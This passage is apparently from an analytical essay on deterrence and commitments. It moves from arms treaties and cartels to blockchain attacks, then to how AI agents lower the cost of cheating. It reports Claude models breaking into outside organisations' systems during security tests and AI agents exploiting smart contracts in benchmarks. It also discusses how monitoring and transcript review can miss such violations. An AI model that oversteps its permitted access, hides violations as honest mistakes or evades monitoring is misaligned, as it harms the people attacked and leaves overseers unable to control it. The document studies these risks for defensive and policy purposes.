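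Some deep agreements had no formal enforcement. The American–Soviet START treaty, signed in 1991, cut the warheads it covered by about 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaty. That is plausible, but it shows how much their theory depends on estimates of what states would have done without a treaty. Informal punishment may also have helped. Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the prospect of retaliation encouraged compliance with some American–Soviet agreements.

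### Violations that punishment would not prevent

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) presents the managerial school's case that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. It argues that this is because officials normally follow established rules without recalculating the costs and benefits each time, and because governments have usually negotiated terms that suit their interests.

Many apparent violations come from unclear treaty wording. GATT prohibited import quotas, for example, but the United States persuaded Japanese steelmakers to limit their exports "voluntarily", and the treaty did not settle whether this was allowed. In other cases a government can't do what it promised. To cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, it has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Such changes can also take years. A larger penalty won't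 make an incapable government comply, so the managerial school recommends technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more openness about what each party is doing.

Downs and colleagues reply with examples of violations that these explanations don't fit. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ships weighed nearly 36,000. A Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced. Confusion about the meaning of "ton" doesn't explain either case. Governments that could have complied with trade rules also broke them because domestic industries wanted protection. These examples show that deliberate violations happen, but not how common they are, because Downs and colleagues chose them as counterexamples.

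Chayes and Chayes don't think anyone can measure the overall rate of compliance. They ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also accept part of the selection argument, saying that governments may settle for a looser treaty if they doubt that others would obey a strict one. But they are more hopeful about the result, because a loose treaty may lead to more serious cooperation later.

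### Hidden cheating and changing members

Successful cheating leaves few records. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's conclusion that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations of the naval treaty. Studies of illegal cartels often have to rely on cases that prosecutors discovered, and Levenstein and Suslow warn that undiscovered cartels may be different. If cheating becomes more secretive as the gain from it rises, the number of known violations could stay the same while the actual number increases.

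Falling prices are also ambiguous. They may mean that a cartel has collapsed, that its members are punishing a cheat, or that they have lowered the price to prevent cheating. Firms can therefore cooperate less during a boom even if none of them violates the agreement.

Changes in membership make comparisons over time even harder. New railways entered the grain trade during the 1880s, so a later price war might reflect their arrival rather than a change in how the original members responded to temptation. One government in Moscow negotiated the arms cuts of the early 1990s, and its successor had to carry them out.

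## Records of attacks on blockchains and their markets

Blockchains give a clearer record than cartels of what happened when cheating was profitable. Anyone can see when a blockchain's recent history is rewritten, whereas a cartel member's secret price cut may never be discovered. Although the attackers usually stay anonymous, the victims often report what they lost.

### Majority attacks on smaller coins

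Budish lists majority attacks on coins that split off from Bitcoin or Ethereum, with the sums stolen taken from press reports.

| Coin and date | Reported theft | Longest stretch rewritten | Value of all coins the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | $18.6 million | 22 blocks (about 4 hours) | $1.0 billion |
| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 blocks (30 minutes) | $560 million |
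| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | $72,000 | 16 blocks (about 3 hours) | $190 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 blocks (13 hours) | $860 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 blocks (15 hours) | $840 million |
| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | Unknown | 7,000 blocks (25 hours) | $760 million |
| Bitcoin SV, June 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | $2.4 billion |
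| Bitcoin SV, August 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | $2.7 billion |

The reports don't include what the attackers spent, but a rough estimate is possible for Bitcoin Gold. It paid miners 12.5 coins per block, worth about $700 in May 2018. By Budish's method, rewriting 22 blocks costs about 30 block rewards, or around $20,000, and the thief took $18.6 million. Deterring a theft of that size would have required a reward of about $620,000 per block. A similar estimate puts the cost of the first August 2020 attack on Ethereum Classic at around $100,000, for a theft of $5.6 million. Both estimates assume that the attacker could rent machines for what honest miners paid. They also leave out the block rewards the attacker collected, which would lower the cost.

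Attackers could realistically rent the machines they needed, because people mined both coins with ordinary graphics cards. Ethereum's miners then used the same kind of hardware and had far more of it, so a small fraction of them could have overwhelmed Ethereum Classic for a day and then gone back to their usual mining. As far as is publicly known, nobody was prosecuted for any of these attacks.

The first public draft of Budish (2018), *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, is dated 3 May, about two weeks before the Bitcoin Gold theft, the first of these attacks. Bitcoin Gold had been running for about six months when the theft occurred. Its reward was probably far too low for most of that time, so a blockchain can go unattacked for months while the incentive constraint is failing badly. An attacker still has to notice the opportunity, organise the attack and find a victim who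 will accept a large payment.

The Bitcoin Gold theft was worth about 74% of what the network's users normally moved in a day, which supports the assumption that attackers can steal more from a network as its use grows. Ethereum Classic's attackers took less in the second attack of August 2020 than in the first, even though they rewrote a longer stretch of the blockchain. Exchanges may have started waiting longer before accepting payments, but the reports have too little detail to confirm this.

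### Monero's disputed majority

Monero is a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. In August 2025 another blockchain project, Qubic, directed its miners' computers to mine Monero and announced a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025) tested that claim in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* by working out which Monero blocks Qubic mined between August and mid-October.

Qubic's share of all blocks averaged about 23%. It approached or passed 50% in a few separate hours, but never reached 51% over a whole day or week. The hourly figures are weak evidence of a majority because Monero adds only about 30 blocks an hour. A miner with 35% of the computing power would, by luck, find half or more of an hour's blocks about one hour in fifteen. But the daily and weekly averages can't rule out a real majority that lasted only a few hours, which could have been long enough to rewrite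 dozens of blocks.

Qubic was practising selfish mining, keeping its new blocks secret for a while. Under the standard formula that Lee and Kim use, a selfish miner that loses every tie needs more than a third of the computing power to profit. Qubic lost nearly all the ties that other miners decided, apparently because its blocks reached them late. In the ten periods when it was most clearly withholding blocks, it had about 28% of the computing power but mined about 26% of the accepted blocks.

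Selfish mining also slowed the growth of Monero's chain, which made the protocol lower the mining difficulty, and Qubic then gained from the lower difficulty. Even so, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly. At Monero's reward of 0.6 coins per block and a price near $290, the 460 missing blocks were worth about $80,000.

That is very little for a campaign that drew worldwide attention. Qubic sold the coins it mined to buy back its own token and pay its miners bonuses, so Lee and Kim suggest that publicity may have been part of the reward. If so, the plan didn't raise the token's price for long. The price was 43% lower in mid-October than at the start of August, while Monero's was down 1%.

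No authority punished Qubic. Monero's users monitored Qubic's network and tried to publish its secret blocks early, and Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and leaving transactions out of the data that outsiders could see. The users' efforts may have made the campaign harder to run, but Lee and Kim could not establish whether they reduced Qubic's earnings.

### A fixed penalty and a $25 million prize

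In April 2023, an Ethereum validator found a much more profitable way to cheat, with nowhere near a majority. It took money from trading bots that profited by buying just before other people's large orders and selling just after. The bots' trades passed through a relay, a go-between that was supposed to keep a block's contents secret until the validator had committed to it. A bug let the validator see the contents early and rearrange the trades at the bots' expense. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) put the loss at about $20 million, and prosecutors later put it at $25 million.

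Ethereum slashed the validator for signing two conflicting blocks. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained quoted Mudit Gupta, a security officer at another blockchain company, who compared the $25 million profit with the $1,800 penalty and said, "The economic incentives are broken here."

The penalty was small by design. According to *Part 2* of eth2book, a technical guide to Ethereum, a slashed validator immediately lost at most 1 ether, worth about $1,800 at the time, and less than 0.1 ether more over the next 36 days. A further penalty grows with the share of all deposits held by validators slashed at around the same time. If that share is $s$, each validator loses about $3s$ of its own deposit, up to the whole of it. Each loses about 30% if the share is a tenth, and everything if it is a third. For a validator acting alone, this further penalty rounds down to zero.

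This rule measures how much a violation threatens Ethereum's record, not how much the violator gained. Even if the validator had lost its whole deposit of 32 ether, worth about $58,000, it would still have gained more than 400 times what it lost. Deterring the attack would have required a deposit of nearly 14,000 ether per validator, which would have excluded almost everyone.

It would also have made accidents ruinous. According to eth2book, every slashing apart from this attack has, as far as anyone can tell, come from operators who ran the same validator on two machines. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reports another mass slashing, in September 2025, in which one validator lost 0.3 ether, or about $1,300. That penalty is reasonable for a configuration mistake, but the protocol can't distinguish a mistake from a theft from the signatures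 alone.

The developers therefore removed the opportunity for the attack without changing the penalty. They released a fix about four hours after the first public report, and relays began revealing a block's contents only after successfully publishing the block. Flashbots then found a related weakness involving validators that requested a block very late. Honest validators are sometimes late too, so there was no way to penalise only the dishonest ones. Relays set a cutoff of two seconds, found that honest validators were missing their turns, and extended it to three seconds.

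The courts have not punished anyone either. US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, in May 2024, and a jury deadlocked about a year and a half later. On 16 November 2026 a federal judge acquitted them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She ruled that prosecutors had not shown any material misrepresentation by the brothers, which the fraud charges required. She added that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, reports that the case depended on false entries in the data sent to the relay, and that these entries did not affect how the relay behaved.

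The judge said she was not deciding whether the conduct was right, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. Other cases could end differently, such as a double spend, which deceives a merchant and looks more like ordinary fraud. In this case, the courts did not supply the penalty that Ethereum lacked in the form of a conviction, but the brothers did face more than two years of criminal proceedings.

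### Votes that control money

Some blockchain projects let token holders vote on how to spend the project's funds. In April 2022 someone borrowed enough money to control a majority of the votes at one such project, Beanstalk Farms, voted to send its funds to their own accounts, and took $182 million.

Budish points out that an attacker who borrows a majority of the votes pays only for the time they hold it. If a lender charges 0.1% for a loan that lasts a few seconds, an attacker can borrow $1 billion worth of voting tokens for $1 million instead of buying them. If voters had to hold their tokens for a month after voting, the attacker would have been left with tokens in a project it had just emptied.

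Votes can also decide questions of fact. When people betting on events on Polymarket dispute an outcome, holders of a token called UMA vote on it. In March 2025 they voted that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although there was no deal. People had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to one before April. One holder reportedly cast about five million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question but gave no refunds.

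Those tokens were worth several million dollars, about as much as the prize, but a voter keeps them afterwards and loses only whatever the vote takes off their price. If a disputed result lowers the price by 5%, a holder with $6 million in tokens loses $300,000. Holders use the same tokens to vote on markets of every size, so someone who would not risk that loss over a small market might risk it over one a hundred times larger. A quarter of the votes was not enough to win alone, though, and other voters may have joined the winning side because they expected it to win or because they read the question differently.

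### Thefts that bypass the ledger

Most people who steal cryptocurrency never attack a blockchain's record. Budish lists 23 large thefts from exchanges and other cryptocurrency businesses between 2011 and 2023, including Beanstalk. They add up to about $6.5 billion, roughly 240 times the known total from the majority attacks in the table. In most of the 23 thefts, the thieves used stolen keys or exploited software flaws.

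In late October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, almost as much as all 23 combined. The FBI blamed North Korea, which American courts cannot easily punish.

The incentive constraint applies to people who can choose whether to keep their promises. An exchange's staff may have excellent reasons to be honest, and a validator may have a large deposit to lose, but neither deters an outsider who steals their keys. The blockchain then correctly carries out the thief's instructions, because they have a valid signature. As the sums grow, thieves can afford to spend more on getting the keys, so a system can fail at high stakes even when every deposit is large enough to satisfy the constraint.

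These easier thefts may also help protect the blockchain's transaction record. Someone with the skill and money to attack Bitcoin could instead look for an exchange with weak security, where the prize has often been hundreds of millions of dollars and the equipment costs almost nothing.

### Why nobody has rewritten Bitcoin's record

Neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum had suffered a majority attack by July 2024, when Budish compiled his lists. The flow cost of mining can't explain Bitcoin's safety. In early 2018 a block reward was worth about $125,000, and outstanding futures contracts, which an attacker could have used to bet against the currency, totaled about $160 million. By 2024 the reward had roughly doubled, while outstanding futures had grown about 150-fold. If the flow cost had deterred attackers, the risk of an attack should have risen sharply.

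In 2018 Budish predicted that Bitcoin would be attacked if it became important enough, for example as a store of value like gold. No such attack has happened, even though Bitcoin's total value has since passed a trillion dollars. Either Bitcoin is still not important enough or other things are protecting it.

The leading explanation is that specialised equipment may deter attackers, who would have to buy it and might make it worthless. This fits the attacks on Bitcoin Gold, Ethereum Classic and Monero, which all ran on general-purpose hardware. But attackers struck Bitcoin SV twice in 2021, although people mine it with the same specialised chips as Bitcoin. Those chips kept their value because the attackers could go back to mining Bitcoin afterwards. Ethereum ran on graphics cards until 2022 and never suffered a successful attack, but it was so large that nobody could easily have hired half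 of its cards. Both exceptions make sense if the risk depends on whether an attacker can get enough machines for a short time and still have a use for them later.

When China cracked down on mining in 2021, Bitcoin's computing power fell by 51% between May and July, so for a few weeks about as many machines were idle as working. Nobody used the idle machines for an attack. They belonged to many different owners, who had no electricity to run them and wanted to go back to mining bitcoins. A large stock of spare equipment therefore isn't enough on its own to bring about an attack.

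Farokhnia and Goharshady argued in 2024 that an attacker could pay for a majority of Bitcoin's computing power, about $6.8 billion, by betting on a fall in Bitcoin's price. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, responds that an outsider would find it hard to assemble the equipment. Even a cheaper attack, using only 30% of the computing power and repeated until it succeeded, would take all the machines that the main manufacturer produces for expansion over two years. It would also need 9.5 gigawatts of electricity, nearly twice what Meta plans for its largest data centre. The machines and running costs would come to about $7.7 billion, plus some $27 billion for buildings and interest. Other miners would notice the shortage of machines long before the attack began.

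Fear of a price collapse is a weaker explanation. Attackers rewrote Ethereum Classic's record three times in August 2020. The currency's total value fell from $860 million before the first attack to $760 million before the third, then peaked the following year at $15.6 billion. Monero's price barely changed during Qubic's widely reported campaign. These prices also reflect movements in the whole market, and an attack on Bitcoin might frighten people far more. Still, an attacker has little reason to be sure that the price would collapse. That uncertainty weakens the deterrent and makes betting on a collapse risky.

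An attacker also has to turn the attack into money. According to DSHR's Blog, people move about $17 billion a day on Bitcoin, but one study found that 90% of the volume had no economic meaning. If that is still true, an attacker who wanted to recover $6.8 billion by double spending would have to reverse every genuine payment made over about four days.

Betting on a price fall also has limits. To earn twice the cost of the attack from a 20% fall, the outsider in the blog's example would need a bet of $83 billion, but outstanding contracts on unregulated exchanges peaked at about $56 billion. The attacker would also have to hold the bet until the attack succeeded, which might take 34 days. In nine months of 2025, ordinary price rises would have wiped out such a bet, made mostly with borrowed money, before the month ended. After a sudden crash, exchanges sometimes cut the winners' payouts because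 the losers can't pay.

DSHR's Blog concludes that an attack by insiders is also infeasible, but its own numbers seem to support this conclusion less strongly. A mining pool that already controlled 30% of the computing power would give up at most about $425 million in rewards. To earn twice that from a 20% fall in Bitcoin's price, it would need a bet of about $4.3 billion, or 8% of the outstanding contracts. If the pool owned its machines, a lasting 20% fall would cost it nearly $2 billion more, based on Budish's estimates of the value of Bitcoin's hardware. It would then need a bet of around $12 billion to break even. But pools mostly coordinate machines that belong to other people, so the operator might not bear that loss.

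The remaining risk is being noticed. Nearly a third of the computing power would seem to disappear for about 17 days, while the largest drop in the previous year was 16%. If anyone noticed, the pool's members could leave, and investigators would have a short list of suspects.

The law's effect is hard to isolate. It applies to small coins as well as large ones, so by itself it doesn't explain why attackers chose the small ones. Police would probably work harder on a theft of billions, and a large miner with buildings and power contracts is much easier to find than someone who rented machines for an evening. But the prospect of a huge investigation didn't prevent the Binance theft, and the people involved in the Ethereum case were acquitted even though they had been identified.

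### Fifteen years without an attack

Bitcoin ran for about fifteen and a half years, from January 2009 to July 2024, without a successful majority attack. If the chance of a successful attack had been a constant 17% a year, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that time. The record therefore rules out a very high annual risk, but the risk could still be high enough to worry a bank.

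The potential gain from an attack has also varied from year to year. In 2010 there was almost nothing to steal, so Bitcoin's early years are evidence about low stakes. Only in the last few years has Bitcoin had tens of billions of dollars in outstanding bets on its price. Ethereum's record is even shorter, because it has used deposits only since September 2022. Before that it was mined, so its earlier years are evidence about a different mechanism.

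The survival of large coins can't show what protected them, because they differ from smaller coins in rewards, equipment, users and legal attention all at once. Protection might require all four together, in which case losing one could matter a great deal. For example, a slump that left half of Bitcoin's machines idle under a single owner would remove a protection that was still partly in place in 2021.

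## How rising AI capability changes the cost of cheating

Bitcoin has gone a long time without a majority attack partly because of the money, skill and organisation an attack would take. AI agents can now do some of the skilled work that attackers used to do themselves or pay others to do. A mechanism can therefore become unsafe even if the deposits and the sums they protect stay the same.

The AI agent may be the party that made a promise, or a tool that an outsider uses to rob the parties. An outsider has no deposit to lose, so only the cost of the attack and the risk of legal punishment deter them.

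### The gain, the odds of detection and the deposit

In the incentive constraint, $g \le pD$, the gain from defection ($g$) depends on skill, because attempts can fail. If the prize is $W$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and costs $c$, then on average

$$g = sW - c$$

Suppose the prize for cheating is 1,000,000, and an agent with a 1% chance of success has to spend 9,000 on trying to cheat. Its expected gain is 1,000. A better agent has a 1.5% chance and spends 5,000, so its expected gain is 10,000. The second agent is only moderately better, but its expected gain is ten times as large because the first agent spends most of its expected winnings on the attempt.

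Capable agents can also gain more by cheating as their owners give them more access. An agent that only drafts invoices can steal much less than one that also pays them.

A more capable agent may also be harder to catch, for example by making a violation look like an honest mistake. The deposit has to be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection, so if the gain doubles and the chance of detection halves, the required deposit quadruples.

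| Gain from defection | 50% chance of detection | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

If cheating gains 1,000 and has a 50% chance of detection, the deposit must be 2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the gain is ten times larger and the chance of detection falls to 10%, the deposit must be 100,000, which is fifty times as much. Requiring cheats to return their gains when caught would halve the first deposit to 1,000 but reduce the second only to 90,000, because nine cheats in ten would never be caught.

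Honest agents have to post the larger deposit too. If tying up money costs 5% a year, a deposit of 2,000 costs 100 a year and one of 100,000 costs 5,000. An agent whose honest work earns 1,000 a year would accept the smaller deposit but refuse the larger one, so the mechanism would lose its honest users before the deposit was large enough to deter dishonest ones.

### Penalties for an agent that owns nothing

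An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so its owner has to provide the deposit. The risk of losing the deposit gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent, but it restrains the agent only if the agent's training or instructions lead it to protect the owner's money. An owner who can't predict what the agent will do, or can't follow its work closely enough to stop it from cheating, may lose the deposit without having decided to cheat.

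Copying an agent can also make a deposit too small to deter cheating. In the table, a deposit of 20,000 is just enough to deter one agent that could gain 10,000 and has a 50% chance of being caught. If the owner runs a hundred copies behind that one deposit, the copies could gain 1,000,000 in total and still lose only 20,000.

Reputation is a weaker deterrent for the same reason. A person who cheats takes a damaged reputation to the next job, but the owner of a distrusted agent can shut it down and start an identical one under a new name. The owner then loses at most the time and money needed to build a new reputation, however much the old agent was trusted with. The threat of shutdown doesn't deter the agent either, unless it has some preference about whether that particular copy keeps running.

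### The price of attacking a smart contract

Smart contracts are a good place to measure the cost of an attack, because they hold money directly and anyone can read their code. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, published a test of ten AI models on 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The models worked on simulated copies of the blockchains, so they took no real money. With up to eight tries per contract, they together exploited 207 of the 405, for a simulated total of $550.1 million.

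Because some of the models may have read about those thefts during training, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at contracts that attackers had stolen from after the models' training data ended. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) exploited 19 of these 34 contracts and took $4.6 million in simulation. A year earlier, the best agents had exploited 2% of them and taken about $5,000. The simulated takings had doubled roughly every 1.3 months.

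That trend depends on very few cases, since two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw, and each agent started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth billions of dollars if that currency is ether. A real attacker would have to borrow the capital needed.

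More skilled agents took more money from the same flaw. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by looking for every pool of money the flaw exposed. Xiao and colleagues also found no meaningful link between how complex an exploit was and how much it earned. Earnings depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time, so the contracts holding the most money were not noticeably harder to rob.

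The researchers ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws to test whether attacks would be profitable without knowing in advance where the flaws were. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth a combined $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract, or $3,476 for the whole search, which leaves a profit of $109 per flaw.

Searching these contracts for flaws is barely profitable, but it would become much more so if searches got cheaper or the contracts held more money. Xiao and colleagues report that over about six months, newer Claude models came to need 70% fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, to produce a successful exploit. If the cost of the whole search fell by as much, the profit per flaw would rise from $109 to about $1,330. The cost of searching a contract doesn't depend on how much money it holds, so if the contracts held ten times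 as much, the total profit would rise from $218 to about $33,500, a more than 150-fold increase.

Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

### Later tests disagree

OpenAI released a similar test, EVMbench, with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026. It covers 117 serious flaws in smart contracts, which together routinely secure more than $100 billion (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). The best model at attacking, GPT-5.3-Codex, exploited 72% of the flaws it was tested on (The Decoder, *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*). The security auditor OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and objected that at least four of the flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited in practice.

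*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) casts doubt on whether benchmark scores predict success in real attacks. Its best agent scored 61.1% on the benchmark's own tasks. But when five agents tried to reproduce 22 real attacks, with up to six hours per attack, all 110 attempts failed. The agents often didn't understand how a contract depended on others, or gave up after several failed transactions.

*EvoPoC* (2026) reports much better results on real cases, using a system that gives a language model organised knowledge about smart contracts. Every model tested with it exploited more than 78% of the cases in one dataset. OpenAI's o3, which was already about a year old, did best at 89.8%. Better supporting software can evidently make an existing model more dangerous, so a safety assessment can go out of date without anyone releasing a new model.

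In *CyberChainBench*, a June 2026 test, models that cost more per case did not reliably produce better attacks. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at $0.37 per case, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 42.3% at $4.45. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92.

These success rates, from zero to almost 90%, come from different contracts, models and tools, so they can't be combined into a single estimate of the cost of an attack. A designer setting the size of a deposit has reason to use the higher rates, because attackers can choose the best tools and the contracts that suit them, and can ignore the 22 cases that no agent could solve.

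Hacking costs have also fallen outside blockchains. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a test of seven widely available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. An earlier model spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. By July 2026 a model could find it for $43, and by September for about $4. Xint sells automated security testing and chose a single flaw, so this is weak evidence about the average rate of decline, but it shows how quickly a flaw that one model failed to find can become cheap to find.

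The models in the blockchain studies are no longer the strongest. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first. Such limits raise the cost of an attack for everyone else until a comparable model is freely available.

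### Signatures and the mathematics behind them

Every commitment on a blockchain depends on cryptography. Slashing, for example, relies on signatures that nobody can forge. An attacker who could forge them could frame an honest validator and make the protocol confiscate that validator's deposit. The attacker could also sign transactions that moved other people's money. Raising the deposits would then make matters worse, because there would be more to steal.

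Some attacks on cryptography improve gradually. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Researchers publicly factored a 768-bit RSA challenge number in 2009, a 795-bit one in 2019 and an 829-bit one in 2020. Users can prepare by choosing longer keys, because each record shows roughly how close factoring has come to the key lengths they use.

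A new mathematical weakness can remove the protection without that warning, and researchers now use AI to look for them. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and had improved an attack on a simplified version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders can check the HAWK result in a few hours by running the attack on a weaker version of the scheme, but the AES result is harder to check.

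In a joint statement in December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

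US agencies had described the danger differently a few days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice, but its joint statement with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. The companies have not named the affected algorithms. The Rupture Brief notes that the joint statement leaves open whether the weaknesses extend to the elliptic-curve mathematics used in Bitcoin's signatures.

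The companies added that the weaknesses had always existed. Years of safe use had therefore shown only that nobody had found them, or that anyone who had found them kept quiet. This uncertainty matters most for long commitments. A deposit locked until 2036 is safe only if its signature scheme withstands ten more years of attacks by AI systems much more capable than today's.

### The same tools in defenders' hands

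Developers can use AI to search for flaws too. The attacker in the 2,849-contract experiment had to spend an average of $1,738 to find one vulnerable contract, while a developer has to check only their own, for $1.22, and can do it before putting any money in. In an August 2026 open letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories predicted more frequent and more complicated AI-driven attacks, but argued that AI was already helping to fix weaknesses that had built up for years (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

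Fixing a flaw seems harder for AI than exploiting it. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of EVMbench's flaws but fixed only 41.5%. In *CyberChainBench*, the best model produced a working fix in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixes stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but almost all of those fixes also stopped ordinary customers from using the contract.

Defenders also have to find nearly everything. If a contract has 20 flaws and a search finds each with a probability of 90%, it has a 12% chance of finding them all. At 99%, the chance is 82%. Even finding a flaw isn't always enough. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of both vulnerable contracts, but one developer didn't reply and the team found no way to contact the other. A volunteer rescued the money from the first contract, and a thief stole from the second.

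AI may do more to raise the probability of detection, because it can read far more records than people can. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 77 working years to review them.

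The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, from January. Anthropic found it only after noticing in August that the earlier search had left out some transcripts. If a deposit could be withdrawn after two weeks, as on many blockchains, its owner would have withdrawn it long before then. Anthropic also relied on Claude to review Claude's own work, so the search could have missed any type of violation that Claude tends to overlook.

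### When safety depends on limited ability

A mechanism does not need a deposit to deter agents that are bad at cheating. If the prize for cheating is 1,000,000 and an attempt costs 5,000, an agent with a 0.1% chance of success loses 4,000 per attempt on average, even if nobody is watching. A better agent with a 10% chance gains 95,000 on average, so a mechanism that had worked without a deposit only because agents lacked skill would now need a large one.

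Some current assurances about AI systems depend on the systems' limited capabilities, so they could weaken as capabilities grow. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

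The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, although it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. Some of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

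Their conclusion applies to the models of July 2026 and may not apply to stronger ones. An assurance based on good monitoring, or on evidence that a model would behave well even when it could get away with cheating, would be more likely to hold for stronger models. One based on limited ability has to be rechecked for each new model, and those checks are getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

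It can be hard to tell when a model has passed a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's separate argument about AI that automates AI research. With much greater access to the company's data, METR again found that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

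## Proposals for AI guarantees that grow with the stakes

A guarantee that depends on AI systems being unable to cheat needs replacing as those systems improve. Researchers who study cooperation between AI agents often suggest that agents make commitments instead, by signing contracts, letting a mediator choose for them or showing each other their code. In 2023, Sun and colleagues objected that this research tends to assume the commitments will hold, although attackers on blockchains had already made millions of dollars by exploiting similar ones.

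### Commitments that attackers can exploit

One weakness is that the mediator could be bribed. Sun and colleagues describe two drivers at a junction who follow a random signal. A driver who goes fast while the other stops gets 7, but the average payoff from following the signal is about 4.3. A driver would therefore pay the signal's operator up to 2.7 for a guaranteed "fast". A single favourable result would not be evidence of a bribe, because the signal is supposed to be random. If every payoff were a thousand times larger, the driver could offer up to 2,700, and an operator who had refused small bribes might accept.

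Mediators can also profit from what they see. Suppose the top two bids are 100 and 60 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. An auctioneer who sees both can add a fake bid of 99, so the winner pays 99 instead of 60. Whoever orders the transactions on a blockchain has the same advantage.

Some methods for training cooperative agents also conflict with privacy, because they let each agent inspect the parameters that determine how the other learns. Companies may want to keep these parameters secret and ask a mediator to vouch for what they are. The mediator could take a bribe to misreport them, and no single agent could prove it. Agents could instead try to work out each other's strategies from their behaviour, but they might cooperate less successfully.

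Most deployed systems punish cheating after the fact instead of preventing it. Sun and colleagues warn that this fails when payoffs have "fat tails", meaning that rare gains are far larger than the usual ones. Suppose cheating gains 10 on 999 days out of 1,000 and 1,000,000 on the remaining day. The average gain is about 1,010, but a penalty of that size won't deter someone who waits for the 1,000,000 day to cheat. They cite the 2023 theft from Ethereum trading bots as a real example.

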